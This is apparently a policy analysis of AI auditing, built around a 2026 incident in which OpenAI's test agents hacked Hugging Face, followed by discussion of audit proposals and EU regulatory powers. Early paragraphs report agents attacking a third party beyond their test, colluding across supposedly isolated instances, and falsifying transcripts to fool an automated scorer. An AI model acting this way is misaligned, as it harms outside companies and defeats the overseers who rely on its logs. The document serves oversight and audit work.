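In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test problems. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The seven agreed questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI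 requested the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned remedies.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Together they reached goals that METR thinks they could not have reached alone. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this.

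The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the set covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Any auditor who depends on a company's data can use the same check.

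The records were not fully reliable. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and they sought ways to make them appear legitimate. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had deliberately misrecorded. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should protect their tools for observing AI systems as carefully as critical security systems. An auditor should prefer logs that the agents cannot edit, and include some unannounced tests in ordinary work.

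The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch them lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed. A model from another company might have been safer, though it could make some of the same errors.

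Outside investigators had much less access than METR had recommended shortly before, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports:

| METR's recommendation | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
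| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for causes | None, because causes in training were out of scope |

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except for a general description of the terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it mentions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits considering whether a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings.

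### Security and secrecy

OpenAI had good reasons for some of these limits. After the internal model attacked another company, OpenAI sensibly deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. Technical details can help other attackers. Goyal and colleagues add that even ordinary queries can help someone copy a model's abilities, extract its training data or get around its safeguards.

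These concerns justify secure rooms, vetted staff and delayed publication, but not excluding the safeguards from the investigation, since the investigators could have reported on them confidentially. Time was a better reason for excluding them, because OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, but nothing obliged OpenAI to allow a longer investigation later. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, which defines reportable incidents narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

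### Proposals for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims, and would examine its computers, staff procedures and internal use of AI as well as its public products. The Hugging Face incident six months later supports including internal use, because an audit limited to released products would have left out the main model involved.

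The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of its four levels, AAL-1, matches the best current practice. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's statements, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach it soon. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

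They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire when those conditions change. That would suit agents well. If an auditor tests a lender's agents with one set of instructions, the result should lapse when the lender rewrites those instructions. Automated monitoring could detect the change, and the auditor could then test the agents again.

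To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at its own offices. But the company would usually still choose and pay the auditor, as under the DSA. Brundage and colleagues call for other ways to pay auditors and for a non-profit body to supervise them under government-approved standards. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also stand to gain from more auditing. The analogy with financial auditing is imperfect, because an accountant can count money far more easily than an auditor can measure how 1,000 agents will behave together.

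### European powers over models and chatbots

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model by querying it or through deeper access, including access to its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

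These powers could give an auditor much better access than the investigators had at OpenAI. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has no authority over an internal research model, like the main one in the Hugging Face incident, until the company releases it.

The DSA regulates the service rather than the model. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the Commission designated under the DSA's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply with the duties on risk assessment, audits and data access.

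Bruns notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI services. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many questions about the designation remain open. For example, if a teenager asks ChatGPT about dieting and it searches the web, the audit covers its answer. It is less clear whether the audit covers an answer based on training alone, and the teenager may not notice any difference. A researcher who requests data should therefore ask for a record of when the system searched.

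Neither set of powers would require anyone to audit the lender's agents from the opening example. The AI Act's duties for credit-scoring systems don't start until December 2027.

### Models, deployments or the whole population

Regulators with limited money have to decide where to concentrate their audits:

| Object of the audit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One audit can serve every company that uses it | Misses the effects of instructions, tools, other agents and users' histories |
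| Each deployment | Measures what affected people receive | Expensive to repeat for thousands of companies |
| The population of systems | Can find the same fault or the same rejected people in many places | Depends on complete registers and honest reports |

Auditing the model is the cheapest way to find faults that appear in every use, such as a tendency to give dangerous instructions, but it reveals little about how agents behave in teams. Auditing deployments addresses that weakness, but a small lender may not know what its supplier's model does or when it changes. The supplier could pay for one audit of the model and announce every update, while each lender tests only its own combination of instructions, tools and data.

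A register of shared models would help when someone finds a fault. If lenders had to record which model version they used for each decision, a regulator could quickly find everyone who had used a faulty one, which was hard to do after the Equifax error. The register could stay confidential so that attackers couldn't use it to choose targets. But it would be a weak predictor of systemic rejection, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share errors, and mixing suppliers had no clear benefit in the freight simulation. To measure rejection directly, a regulator could send the same test applications to a sample of the registered systems.

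Unlike laboratory tests, incident reports cover real events, but only those that somebody notices. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Comparing such counts between companies requires knowing how much each one uses its agents. If one company reports 10 incidents in a million runs and another reports 2 in 10,000, the second has fewer incidents but a rate 20 times as high. Companies should therefore also report the number of runs and how closely they monitored them, because a company that doesn't look for incidents will report none.
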